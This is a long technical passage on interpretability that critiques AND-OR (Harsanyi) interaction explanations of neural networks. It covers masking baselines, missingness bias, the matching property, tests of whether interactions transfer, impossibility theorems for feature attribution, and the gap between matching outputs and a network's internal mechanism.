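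An AND interaction between two phrases is similarly the sum of every token-level interaction that involves at least one token from each phrase and none from outside. For two phrases of three tokens each, there are 7 × 7 = 49 of these, with orders from two to six, and those with opposite signs can cancel. "Order" therefore measures how many of the analyst's units interact, and it is comparable between studies only if the studies divide their inputs in similar ways.

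The study of legal judgments illustrates both grouping and fixed context. Legal experts chose ten phrases from each case and marked each as relevant to the verdict, irrelevant or forbidden. In one case, the question is what Andy is guilty of, and phrases such as "hit" and "with a shovel" are forbidden because they describe what Bob did. An AND interaction counts as unreliable if it contains a forbidden phrase or no relevant phrase. The study reports that over half of the models' interactions represent clearly unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment.

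But the names are not among the ten variables, so they presumably stay in place. The effect of "hit" then includes any interaction between "hit" and "Bob", and we can't tell from it whether the model takes into account who did the hitting. According to the study, the theorem only "partially guarantees" that we can treat the interactions as patterns the model uses. Making the names variables as well would help test whether the model confuses the two men.

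### Masked inputs unlike the training data

Networks learn from complete images and sentences, so their outputs on masked ones may reflect the mask as much as the missing content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. When they blacked out patches of photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when they covered the least relevant patches first, and with a quarter of the image covered, the predictions had little connection to the photograph.

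This also made explanations unreliable. The team used LIME, which scores regions of an image by switching them on and off, with eight baseline colours. For ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important with one colour agreed with those for another hardly better than random choices would.

A network's response to the mask can also produce a misleading interaction. Suppose a network scores a photograph at 5 and subtracts 4 if it detects a black square anywhere. Take two background patches that are irrelevant to the category. The output is 5 with both present and 1 if black squares mask either or both, so the list shows a strong AND pattern between them, with an interaction of 5 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 4. With ten such patches, the list contains only a constant of 1 and an interaction of 4 among all ten. It is extremely sparse and matches all 1,024 outputs, so neither matching nor a count of interactions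 would reveal the problem.

Some networks allow a more natural kind of masking. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave out the patches they wanted to remove. The transformers mostly kept their original predictions or switched to related ones. Training ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing also made its predictions more stable, but an analyst who retrains a network is then explaining a different one. The experiments masked pixels rather than blocks of a feature map, so they don't show how large the bias is in the set-up of Zhang and colleagues.

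More recent work suggests that the bias is often easy to reduce. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied it in medical images, medical questions and patient records. In one brain scan, masking irrelevant regions changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumor was still visible. Without changing the networks, they applied a linear correction to the logits, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on the complete inputs. This consistently reduced the bias, often by more than retraining did, so they call the bias a superficial artifact in many cases. Changing the replacement values gave inconsistent results, and one model type's built-in handling of missing values sometimes made the bias worse. They caution that a linear correction may not be enough for every kind of model.

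The corrected outputs do not necessarily show what the network would do if the information were truly absent, because the correction rewards keeping the original prediction even when the mask has removed the evidence for it. The correction also changes the interactions. If v is a logit, a single linear correction replaces each interaction with a weighted sum of the interactions for all the categories. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each proportion of masked features, which can add further interactions because the correction then depends on how many variables are present. Matching holds for both the original and the corrected outputs, so we can't use it to choose which to explain.

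### Realistic replacements and their cost

One response is to avoid unrealistic inputs by staying on the data manifold, the set of inputs that could plausibly occur in the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) presents evidence against explanations that rely on inputs outside it, and proposes either learning to fill in the missing features realistically or learning the values of v directly. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many black pixels "dog", which would distort the explanation of its output for a real dog. It also cites work by Slack and colleagues, who manipulated a model's Shapley values by changing the model only outside the data manifold. Since Shapley values are weighted sums of Harsanyi interactions, the interactions must have changed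 too, even though the model behaved as before on realistic data.

Realistic replacements also have a disadvantage. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that explanations based on them depend too much on the data and can mislead people about the model. A model from Il Idrissi and colleagues, f = x1 + x2 + x1x2, illustrates the problem. Both variables follow the standard bell curve, and v(S) is the average output given the variables in S. At the input (1, 1), the interaction between x1 and x2 is 1 if they are uncorrelated in the data, as the formula suggests. If their correlation is 0.5, the interaction is −0.5. The model and the input are the same, but the sign changes because x1 now carries information about x2.

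Taufiq and colleagues propose restricting the model to inputs on the data manifold while making the explanation depend less on the data distribution. The Harsanyi formula can use the values from any of these approaches. But when v(S) is an average, it is no longer the network's output on one masked input, so matching means that the interactions reproduce the averages.

### The response is still a fact about the network

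Zhang's group partly answers the worry about unrealistic inputs. Ren, Zhou and colleagues argue that a baseline can look strange to people without creating strange features inside a network, because networks differ in what they respond to. They would judge a baseline by the patterns it removes and creates, not by its appearance. They report that white noise triggered far fewer salient interactions than normal images did. This is a fair point, but as the black squares example shows, a network can respond strongly to a mask and still have a very short list of interactions.

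A more general reply also seems right, but incomplete: the network really does produce these outputs on masked inputs. If black squares make it predict a crossword puzzle, that is a weakness, and it matters to anyone who plans to use the network with a partly blocked camera. Interactions calculated with black squares describe this behaviour correctly.

A difficulty arises when someone uses the same numbers to say what a patch or a word contributed to the answer on the original input. That requires a comparison with an input where the patch or word is absent, and for a word, absence can mean deleting it, replacing it with a neutral embedding or averaging over other words that might have stood there. Each gives a different comparison, and nothing in the network determines which one the reader had in mind. An analyst can at least check how much the interactions depend on this choice by extracting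 them with several reasonable baselines, as Jain and colleagues did with LIME. An interaction that keeps its sign and approximate size across all of them is much less likely to come from the mask.

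## Inputs that are not masked versions of the explained one

The logical model describes the network at only 2^n points, whichever baselines, variables and output an analyst chooses. Zhang and colleagues define its output h only for the masked versions of the explained input. For an input of two numbers, x1 and x2, with baselines b1 and b2, the four masked versions are the corners of a rectangle. h is undefined at every other point, inside the rectangle or outside it.

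The matching property leaves even more inputs uncovered when the input is text. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 300,000 sentences differ from "sit down and take it easy" in exactly one word, and none of them is among the original's 64 masked versions. Changing "easy" to "slowly" doesn't affect the 32 versions that mask the last word, so the network's outputs on those are already known. The other 32, including the new sentence itself, contain "slowly", and the interactions computed for the original sentence include none for that word.

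The masked versions cover every possible input only if each variable has just two possible values and masking swaps one for the other. For example, a network might read strings of ten binary digits. If the explained string is all ones and the baseline is zero, the 1,024 masked versions include every possible string, so the matching property describes the network's behaviour completely. Pixels and words have more than two possible values, so the masked versions of a photograph or sentence don't cover every possible input.

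### A term that no interaction detects

Let z1 be the value of the first variable in whatever input the network receives. To the network's output, add

K(z1 − x1)²(z1 − b1)²,

where K is any constant. In every masked version, z1 is either x1 or b1, so one of the brackets is zero and the output stays the same. All the interactions therefore stay the same too, whether AND or OR, along with every short list and its R².

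Let x1 = 1, b1 = 0 and K = 100. At z1 = 0.5, the new term adds 100 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25. At z1 = 2, it adds 100 × 1 × 4 = 400. If the output is measured in log odds, adding 6.25 raises a probability of 50% to 99.8%. Since K can be any number, the matching property sets no limit on how much the two networks can differ on inputs that are not masked versions. Because the brackets are squared, the slope of the new term is also zero at z1 = x1 and z1 = b1, so the two networks have the same slopes at every masked version.

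Although no one would train a network containing this polynomial, three ordinary units can add a bump that is zero at 0 and 1 and large in between, and large networks have millions of units. The construction shows only that an exact match can't rule out this behavior, not that it occurs in real networks.

A limit on how fast the output changes could rule this out. If the output can change by at most 2 for each unit of z1, then at z1 = 0.5 it lies within 1 of the known outputs on either side. The analyst would have to establish that limit separately, because it can't be inferred from the outputs on the masked versions. Zhang's group relies instead on evidence that the same interactions appear in other inputs and in other networks.

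### Do the same interactions recur in other inputs?

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledge that the interactions might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes them sum to the network's output. If so, they argue, an interaction that is salient in one input would probably not be salient in another.

In their test, they extract the salient interactions from each input in a category, count how often each set of variables occurs, and keep the k most frequent as a dictionary. Across networks for tables, images and point clouds, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions contained, on average, more than 60% to 80% of an input's salient interactions. A recurring interaction also tended to have the same sign each time, with an average agreement usually above 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is an even split.

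Interactions in two inputs can be compared only if the variables correspond, because an interaction is identified by the variables in it. In two photographs cut into grids, block 5 may be a dog's ear in one and grass in the other. For their 2026 test, Zhang and colleagues therefore annotated nine parts by hand. In 50 faces with glasses from the CelebA data set, these were the forehead, each eye, the nose, each cheek, the mouth, the chin and the hair. In 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, they included the seat, the light and the two wheels. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in the faces and 68.7% in the motorbikes.

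Nine parts give 1,024 possible AND and OR interactions, so a dictionary of 100 chosen at random would cover about 10% of them. Choosing the most frequent ones raises the coverage expected by chance, because the dictionary is built from the same inputs used to score it. If each of 50 faces had 30 salient interactions picked at random, the dictionary would cover about 25%, far below the reported 83.0%.

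But salient interactions are not spread evenly over all sets. Nine parts give only 45 sets of one or two parts, and counting each as both an AND and an OR interaction makes 90. A dictionary of 100 therefore has room for every interaction of order one or two. If 83% of the salient interactions in each face were that small, the dictionary would cover that 83% even if no two faces shared a pair. Zhang and colleagues don't report a chance level or the orders of the interactions the dictionary covered. Random sets with the same mix of orders would be the right comparison.

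Some of the recurrence in one of Li and Zhang's data sets is guaranteed. They tested a noughts-and-crosses network on boards that all had the same winning row in squares 4, 5 and 6. These boards are identical when the other squares are masked, so the plain AND formula gives each of the seven interactions within that row the same value on every board. This would also be true for an untrained network.

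The experiments with noise are more convincing. When some of the training examples were given random labels, or noise was added to the inputs, the dictionaries covered fewer of the trained network's interactions and the signs agreed less often. The match is exact in all these networks, so the measures of transfer detect a difference that matching doesn't. The mix of orders could still account for part of the drop, since memorising random labels may well strengthen the middle orders, where there are many more possible sets.

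The dictionary score counts the interactions that recur but does not measure their size. In five motorbike examples from Ren and colleagues' paper on sparsity, the sizes were also fairly stable. The interaction between the light and the front wheel ranged from 1.72 to 1.96, and one between the front wheel and two parts of the frame ranged from −1.23 to −0.84. Five examples are too few to tell how common this stability is.

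### Do different networks share interactions?

Li and Zhang also compared pairs of networks trained for the same task on the same input. Between 50% and 95% of the first network's salient interactions were also salient in the second, and the overlap was higher for the strongest interactions. For random sets of the same size, the overlap was usually below 5%.

A baseline of randomly drawn interactions is too easy to beat. Suppose two networks with ten input variables each have 30 salient interactions, made up of all ten single effects and 20 random pairs. They will share the ten single effects and about nine pairs expected by chance, which is about 63% of each network's salient interactions. If each set of 30 were drawn at random from all 1,023 possible interactions, the overlap would be about 3%.

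There was also a problem with the extraction itself. As the earlier examples showed, an analyst can often divide the same outputs between AND and OR interactions in several equally good ways. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the usual search twice on the same network and the same sentence, starting from different random splits. They compared the 100 strongest interactions of each kind:

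| Network | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

With ten variables, two random selections of 100 out of 1,024 would overlap by 9.8%, so the AND lists from two BERT-base runs overlapped hardly more than random lists would. If a network's lists from two runs don't match, we can learn little about either network from a poor match between its list and another network's.

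Chen and colleagues therefore changed the search to extract interactions from several networks at once. For each set of variables, the new penalty mainly counts the largest effect among the networks. Once one network has a strong interaction, the same interaction in another network adds little to the penalty, while a different one adds its full amount. The method also encourages the networks to split their outputs in similar ways. In an example sentence, two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions with this method and 16 with the old one.

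This makes the lists more consistent, but some of the agreement comes from the search itself. Suppose network A computes x1 + x2 and network B computes x1 AND x2. Network A has the two lists with equal totals described earlier: 1 for each variable, or 1 each for the AND pair and the OR pair. B's list with the smallest total is 1 for the AND pair. If we count only the larger of the two networks' effects for each entry, the joint total is 3 when A uses the single variables and 2 when A uses the pairs. The new search therefore gives A and B a shared AND interaction. If B had computed x1 alone, the same search would have described A as two independent effects. Network A is the same in both cases, and both lists match its outputs exactly.

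Agreement between networks is stronger evidence about the task than about either network. Chen and colleagues discount interactions found in only one network, but someone deciding whether to trust that network would want its overfitted patterns on the list. Both networks receive the same masked versions of the same input, so the overlap measures how similarly they respond to masking. It does not show whether either list holds for a new input.

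### Two networks trained on separate halves of the data

A 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to addressing new inputs. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, into two halves, trained a VGG-16 network on each, and measured how much of the first network's interaction effect the second shared. They call the shared part generalizable because the second network learned from images the first had never seen.

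An interaction counts as shared if it is salient and has the same sign in both networks. Zhang and colleagues use Chen's joint extraction, so their result includes any agreement that method creates. They found that the networks shared over 70% of the effect at order one but only 32.75% at order six. Over all orders, the networks shared 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect.

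These are shares of the total effect, not of the number of interactions. If the first network has one shared interaction with an effect of 10 and ten unshared ones with an effect of 1 each, the share is 50%, although only one of the eleven interactions is shared. The shared interaction's effect of 10 counts in full even if its effect in the second network is only just salient.

For both positive and negative interactions, more than half of the effect is unshared between the two networks. By this measure, most of the first network's list would probably have been different if that network had trained on the other half of the photographs. This is compatible with a perfect match in both networks, but it is a reason to be careful about reading a list of interactions as knowledge about the task.

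The decline from order one to order six fits other results from the group. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* (2025) also found, in four small image and language networks, less overlap at high orders, and concluded that complex interactions generalize less well. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* divides a network's interactions into generalizable ones, which decline as the order rises, and non-generalizable ones, which peak in the middle orders.

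Poor generalization may not be the only cause. Noise in the outputs affects high-order interactions most, which would reduce their overlap even between networks that had learned the same thing. Overlap by chance is also more likely at low orders. With ten variables, there are ten sets of size one and 210 of size six. If each network had eight salient single effects and 20 salient AND interactions of order six, all placed at random, the expected overlap would be 80% at order one and about 10% at order six, before checking the signs. Zhang and colleagues give no chance level here either. The 32.75% at order six is quite possibly stronger evidence of common learning than the 70% at order one.

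The test also replaces a more laborious search. According to *Technical Report* (2025), where the group introduced the test, an earlier definition required an interaction to generalize to unseen test samples but gave no efficient way to check this. Training a second network on the test samples avoids the search, on the assumption that this network captures the patterns those samples contain. The second network may also have behaviors unrelated to the samples, such as a characteristic response to masked blocks, which the first network would share because it has the same architecture and receives the same mask.

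Language models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. The models in each pair shared a large part of their interaction effects, especially at orders one and two. For each prompt, they explained the word to which both models assigned the highest probability, so the comparison covers only prompts for which the models' top predictions matched.

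### Does a short list for each input imply transfer?

Ren and colleagues suggest that transfer between inputs follows from sparsity and matching, so it needs no separate evidence. They argue in two sentences that if interactions did not transfer, the network would use different salient interactions for different inputs, and the number of patterns it encodes would become "explosively large".

Sparsity limits the number of interactions listed for each input, but not the number of different interactions across all inputs. Suppose a network handles 1,000 inputs, each with ten variables, and no two inputs share any values. Each input has its own set of one to nine variables, which is possible because there are 1,022 such sets. On a masked version of an input, the output is 1 if the input's whole set is present and 0 otherwise, plus 0.01 for each of the ten variables that is present.

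Each input then has exactly one salient interaction, and the full list of interactions matches all its masked outputs. The outputs also satisfy the three assumptions behind the proof of sparsity. They have no interaction of order ten, they rise on average with every variable added, and they never fall to zero while a variable remains unmasked, so a suitable constant p exists. But no two inputs share a salient interaction, and a dictionary of 100 would cover only 10% of them. The network uses 1,000 patterns in all, which is possible if it is large enough to store them.

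Ren and colleagues would need a further premise limiting the total number of patterns to complete their argument. This premise is plausible for a network that does well on new photographs, since it can hardly have memorised a separate pattern for each one. But the features that the photographs share may not be AND or OR rules over the analyst's variables. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier handles new cases by comparing them with stored examples, and its interactions were of very high order.

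Other work by the same group supports treating transfer as an observation. Li and Zhang wrote that they had no proof of transfer and that there may not be one. Chen and colleagues say that interactions can satisfy both sparsity and matching and still fail to transfer between networks.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

A well-known negative result seems at first to settle whether explanations of this kind can extend to new inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each feature one score. Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

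- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the output on the input and the average output on the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients of the output along the path from the baseline to the input.

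Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can tell from a feature's score how the model behaves when that feature changes slightly, such as whether a higher credit rating would help a loan applicant. They prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. A test that uses only the score therefore can't do better than guessing in the worst case. Its chance of recognising a model whose output rises with the feature and its chance of recognising one whose output falls add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

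A single feature that is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline shows why. By completeness, its score is f(1) − f(0). If the score is 2, the output may have risen steadily from 0 to 2 as the feature went from 0 to 1, or it may have risen to 3 and be falling again when the feature reaches 1.

The proof requires a baseline that extends outside the small region of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that region with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. Even for much simpler models of the form ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, varying one feature by up to 10% of its range, and found that SHAP and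 Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Simple gradients did better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method they tried was about as good as guessing.

The theorems apply to the Shapley values an analyst can calculate from a full list of interactions but not, strictly speaking, to the list itself. The list has up to 2^n scores instead of one per feature, and it contains more information than the Shapley values.

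However, the full list fails in much the same way for the question about small changes. Adding K(z1 − x1)(z1 − b1)² to a network, with the first bracket no longer squared, leaves all the masked outputs unchanged, but if x1 = 1 and b1 = 0, it changes the slope at x1 by K. If the slope there was originally 1, then near x1 the output rises with z1 when K = 10 and falls when K = −10. The two networks have identical interactions, so any rule for reading the direction from the list gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. This result is slightly weaker than the original theorem, which also covers models with different outputs on the explained input, because the full list can tell those models apart.

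Scoring groups of features instead of single features does solve some problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. Interactions have a similar advantage over Shapley values, but only in predicting the network's outputs on masked versions of the input. Group scores give no more information than single-feature scores about values between x1 and b1.

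### Predicting an output before running the network

The transfer experiments compare lists of interactions, each obtained by running the network on the input in question. Li and Zhang also describe using a dictionary to approximate the output on other inputs. The dictionary specifies which interactions to add up, but the analyst still has to run the network on each new input to find the sizes of their effects.

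A direct test would extract the interactions from one collection of inputs, fix both the sets and their effects, and predict the outputs on new inputs before running the network on them. But with the nine facial parts, every new unmasked face has all nine, so every interaction counts and the prediction is the same total for every face. The network's outputs presumably differ from face to face, because one person's glasses are clear and another's are half hidden by hair. An interaction records only whether a part is present or masked, so the analyst would need a further rule for how its effect depends on what the part looks like.

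Words are easier to test, because the same word can occur in many sentences. Suppose "not" and "good" together add −4 in the reviews an analyst has already explained. The analyst might predict that they also add −4 in a new review that contains both. That may well be right for "not a good film", but it is probably wrong for "not dull, and good throughout", because the network may respond to word order or to what "not" refers to. The analyst could score such predictions on a few thousand unseen reviews, using R² or the average error.

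An analyst would need to compare the result with that of another method using the same number of network runs. Explaining one review with ten variables takes 1,024 runs, which could instead give the network's outputs on 1,024 different real reviews. The analyst could fit a simple model with one weight per word to those outputs, then see which method better predicts the network's outputs on unseen reviews. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model's behaviour, then running the model on the inputs needed to find out.

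## What matching outputs says about internal computation

Two networks can give the same output on every possible input and still compute it differently. We can't distinguish such networks with an explanation based only on their outputs, however many inputs we run them on.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Take two small networks, each with inputs x1 and x2 and one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output):

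- Network A: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- Network B: x1 + x2 − 1 + ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

ReLU, a standard part of real networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In B, x1 + x2 − 1 reaches the output without passing through the hidden unit, as in networks with skip connections.

For any number z, ReLU(z) equals z + ReLU(−z), so A and B agree for all real values of x1 and x2. Their interactions therefore agree for every input and every baseline. In the earlier example of a term that vanishes on the masked versions, one run on another input would have exposed the difference, but here no input produces different outputs from A and B.

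The hidden units behave quite differently, however. The table uses 1 for a variable that is present and 0 for one that is masked.

| Variables present | Output of A and B | A's hidden unit | B's hidden unit | A with its unit set to 0 | B with its unit set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The list of interactions has one entry, an AND interaction of 1 between x1 and x2. This happens to describe A's internal computation well, because A's hidden unit is active only when both variables are present. B's hidden unit is active only when both are absent, and it raises the output from −1 to 0. When both variables are present, B's output comes entirely from the direct path.

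Setting the hidden unit to zero makes A output 0 for every input and B output x1 + x2 − 1. When both variables are present, this changes only A's output.

Someone who only uses the outputs can treat A and B as the same network. The difference matters to anyone who wants to edit or monitor the inside, since an alarm attached to the hidden unit would go off in opposite situations in the two networks. Nobody can test a large network on every input, so another reason to study its mechanism is to predict what it will do on the rest. For example, we can calculate from A's formula that its output for x1 = 3 and x2 = 5 is 7, but we can't calculate this from the interaction of 1.

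### What the ground-truth tests establish

Jie Ren and colleagues tested whether their method recovers patterns that they knew in advance. Some tests used functions such as

y = x1x3 + x3x4x5 + x4x6,

where each variable is 0 or 1. A product of such variables is 1 only when all of them are 1, so the known patterns are the three products. For a function with m known patterns, the team took the m strongest interactions. The score is the number of patterns that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one.

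| What the team explained | Harsanyi interactions | Shapley interaction index | Shapley Taylor index, up to pairs | Shapley Taylor index, up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions like the one above | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Functions from the group's work on baselines | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer network trained on AND-OR functions | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| The same with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

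The 1.00 in the top row follows from algebra. If every variable is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, the Harsanyi formula returns the coefficients of the polynomial, so a lower score would mean a bug in the program. Some of the rival methods could not have scored well because an index that stops at pairs cannot list x3x4x5. On the function above, such an index can share at most two patterns with the true list, so its score is at most 2/4, or 0.5.

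The two trained networks are a real test because they learned the functions from examples and presumably reproduced them with small errors, which the Harsanyi formula can turn into large false interactions. This evidently happened very little. If a function has ten known patterns, a single mistake lowers the score to 9/11, or 0.82, so an average of 0.97 allows about one such mistake in every six inputs. The method can recover AND and OR patterns from the outputs of a network that has learned them imperfectly, and it does so better than the other indices.

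The test doesn't establish whether those patterns exist inside the network. The team assumed that a network trained on a function has that function's patterns, which is the point in dispute. A network trained on "x1 and x2" could end up as A or B and would score 1.00 either way.

The choice of functions also favours the method, because the researchers wrote the known patterns in the method's own terms, as AND and OR interactions. If they had trained a network to count votes, as in the earlier majority example, that rule could not have appeared in a list of such interactions, and it would have been hard to define a score for recovering it.

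A harder test of tools that study a network's internals is to use them on a model whose internal parts are known. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), a testbed of this kind, evaluates transcoders, which are readable substitutes that learn to imitate one layer of a network. The transcoder nearly matched the layer's outputs, with a normalised squared error of only 0.01, but its features matched the layer's true parts only moderately well. The average similarity between the direction in which each feature pushes the output and the true direction was 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match.

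### What "causal" means in the causal graph

The causal graph that Ren and colleagues built from the interactions has three layers: the words, a node for each set of words, and the output. They use "causal" only for the relation between the network's input and its output. That use is justified because masking is an intervention on the input, which shows more than a correlation. In the three-word example from the opening section, masking "easy" causes the output to drop from 2.4 to 0.1.

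We need a different kind of evidence for the middle layer. In the graph, we can set the node for "take it easy" to 0 while keeping all three words, and the output falls from 2.4 to 0.4. Masking can't do this, because it can switch off that node only by removing a word, which switches off other nodes too. To test the node in the network, we would have to find an internal component that plays the same role and change it directly. A's hidden unit plays that role, since setting it to zero has exactly the effect that the graph predicts, but B's hidden unit does not.

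Foutter and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness in driving software by this sort of intervention. If someone overwrites the software's written decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the planned path must turn right. They consider such tests impractical to optimise for directly, so they train a critic to check whether the written steps are consistent. They also prove that consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient. The matching property is similar, because a proposed mechanism must match the outputs to be correct but can match them and still be wrong.

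Ren and colleagues shorten the causal graph by merging groups of words that recur in several patterns, which also makes it look even more like a mechanism. If "it" and "easy" often occur together, they become a node of their own, and "take it easy" becomes "take" plus that node. The result is an And-Or graph with several layers. The procedure chooses the groups by minimum description length, which means choosing the graph that takes the least information to write down. Its input is the list of interactions, so the graph's layers need not correspond to layers of the network.

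### Do interactions belong to the whole network?

Zhang and colleagues (2026) locate interactions in the entire network rather than in particular neurons. They suggest that interactions may be more fundamental because they transfer between inputs and between networks, "whereas individual neurons do not exhibit similar transferability".

An interaction need not have a neuron of its own. In B, the direct path and the hidden unit together produce the interaction between x1 and x2, so a search for an "AND neuron" would fail. But an interaction can be a property of the whole network, as accuracy is, without describing how the network works.

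The evidence for the comparison with neurons is thin. Zhang and colleagues describe several tests of whether interactions transfer, but their main text and methods contain no corresponding test for neurons. Such a test would first have to match neurons across networks by what they respond to, because a neuron's position in its layer is arbitrary. One can reorder the neurons, along with their connections, without changing any output. Interactions don't need this matching because they are identified by parts of the input, such as "light and front wheel", which are the same for every network.

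Single neurons are also a poor comparison for interactions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated things, because networks store more features than they have neurons. Researchers therefore try to separate the activations into cleaner features first. Many of them expect these features and the circuits that connect them to recur across networks, which is called the universality hypothesis. A standard example is the induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text, it predicts "Sally" after a later "Aunt". It would be more useful to compare interactions with features and circuits like these.

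Interactions don't always transfer well between networks. In 2023, Ren and colleagues compared pairs of normally trained networks that had the same architecture but different starting parameters. The average similarity of their interactions ranged from 0.25 to 0.60, where 1 means identical.

Even excellent transfer would not show that interactions are closer to the mechanism. For example, A's interaction transfers perfectly to B, although the two networks' hidden units do opposite things.

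### Interactions from successive layers

Zhang's group has also tried to follow interactions through a network. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) keep the trained network fixed and train a linear classifier on each layer's features to perform the network's own task. They then run all the masked versions of an input, record each classifier's log odds for the correct category, and extract AND and OR interactions from these as usual. They compare each layer's list of interactions with the list for the network's final output.

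Suppose the interaction between an eye and a nose is 3 at some layer and 2 in the final output. The measure counts 2 as overlap and 1 as "forgotten". If the interaction were instead 1 at that layer, the overlap would be 1 and the remaining 1 would count as "new". Interactions with opposite signs have no overlap.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to image networks and to two language models that classify film reviews. In most of them, the early and middle layers already contained most of the final interactions, along with many that the final output lacked. The share of these extra interactions first rose and then fell, so the later layers seemed mainly to remove them. High-order interactions took longer to form and remained incomplete even in later layers.

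This account is more informative than a list of interactions for the output alone, and the results could have been different. But the interactions come from classifiers, usually called probes, that the researchers added. A probe may rely on a feature that the next layer multiplies by zero. The measure would then count an interaction as forgotten even though the network had never used it. A probe can also miss information that a layer stores in a form no linear classifier can read. If a later layer makes that information readable, the measure counts the interaction as new.

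In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that what a probe learns may differ from what the network uses. They reply that this difference is central to their research, because they find that networks learn redundant features and later discard them. But this reply assumes that the surplus interactions came from the network rather than the probe. They also cite the similarity between neighbouring layers' lists of interactions as partial evidence of faithfulness. But neighbouring layers often have similar features, so similar probes are to be expected whether or not the network uses the interactions on those lists.

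An intervention would be more convincing. If an analyst altered a layer's features to remove the interaction between the eye and the nose, and it then disappeared from the final output too, the network must have been using those features.

### A network built from interactions

Another approach is to build a network whose units compute interactions by design. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, impose two requirements on every hidden unit:

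- The unit depends only on a certain set of input variables, called its receptive field.
- Masking any variable in that set makes the unit's activation zero.

Each unit takes a weighted sum of some earlier units, its children, and sets the sum to 0 if any child is inactive. It then applies a ReLU. The unit's receptive field is the union of its children's receptive fields. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units.

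The interaction of a set S is then the sum of the weighted activations of all units whose receptive field is exactly S. So in a HarsanyiNet, the claim that "the network computes an interaction between these three variables" refers to particular units, which an analyst can find and switch off. Switching off a unit also switches off every later unit that has it as a child, so this may remove more than one interaction. On 0/1 inputs, network A's hidden unit meets both requirements, but network B's fails the second because it is active when both variables are masked.

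The design's main purpose was speed. Because each interaction is available inside the network, a single run gives exact Shapley values, and Chen and colleagues measured errors of only about 10⁻⁷ or less. The network reached 99.16% accuracy on handwritten digits and 89.34% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Deep ShapNet, an earlier design that only approximates Shapley values, reached 93.85% and 73.51%.

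HarsanyiNet shows that a useful network can work by computing AND interactions. Its architecture forces it to work this way, and an ordinary network has no comparable constraint. Its units are also tied to one baseline value, zero. If an analyst masked a variable with some other value, the units that depend on it might not switch off. For images, the variables are features from an initial convolutional layer, so the guarantee applies to those features and not to the original pixels.

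An analyst could train a HarsanyiNet to imitate an existing network and then examine its units. This would explain the HarsanyiNet exactly, but matching outputs alone would not show that the explanation also applied to the original network.

### Circuit analysis has a similar problem

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a network directly. They look for circuits, parts of the network that together produce a certain behaviour, and try to describe the algorithm each circuit carries out. To check a description, they change internal activations and observe the effect on the output. One such change is enough to distinguish A from B.

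Matching outputs is not always enough to single out one explanation of a network's computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and many different circuits computed XOR perfectly by themselves. The units in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in several valid ways.

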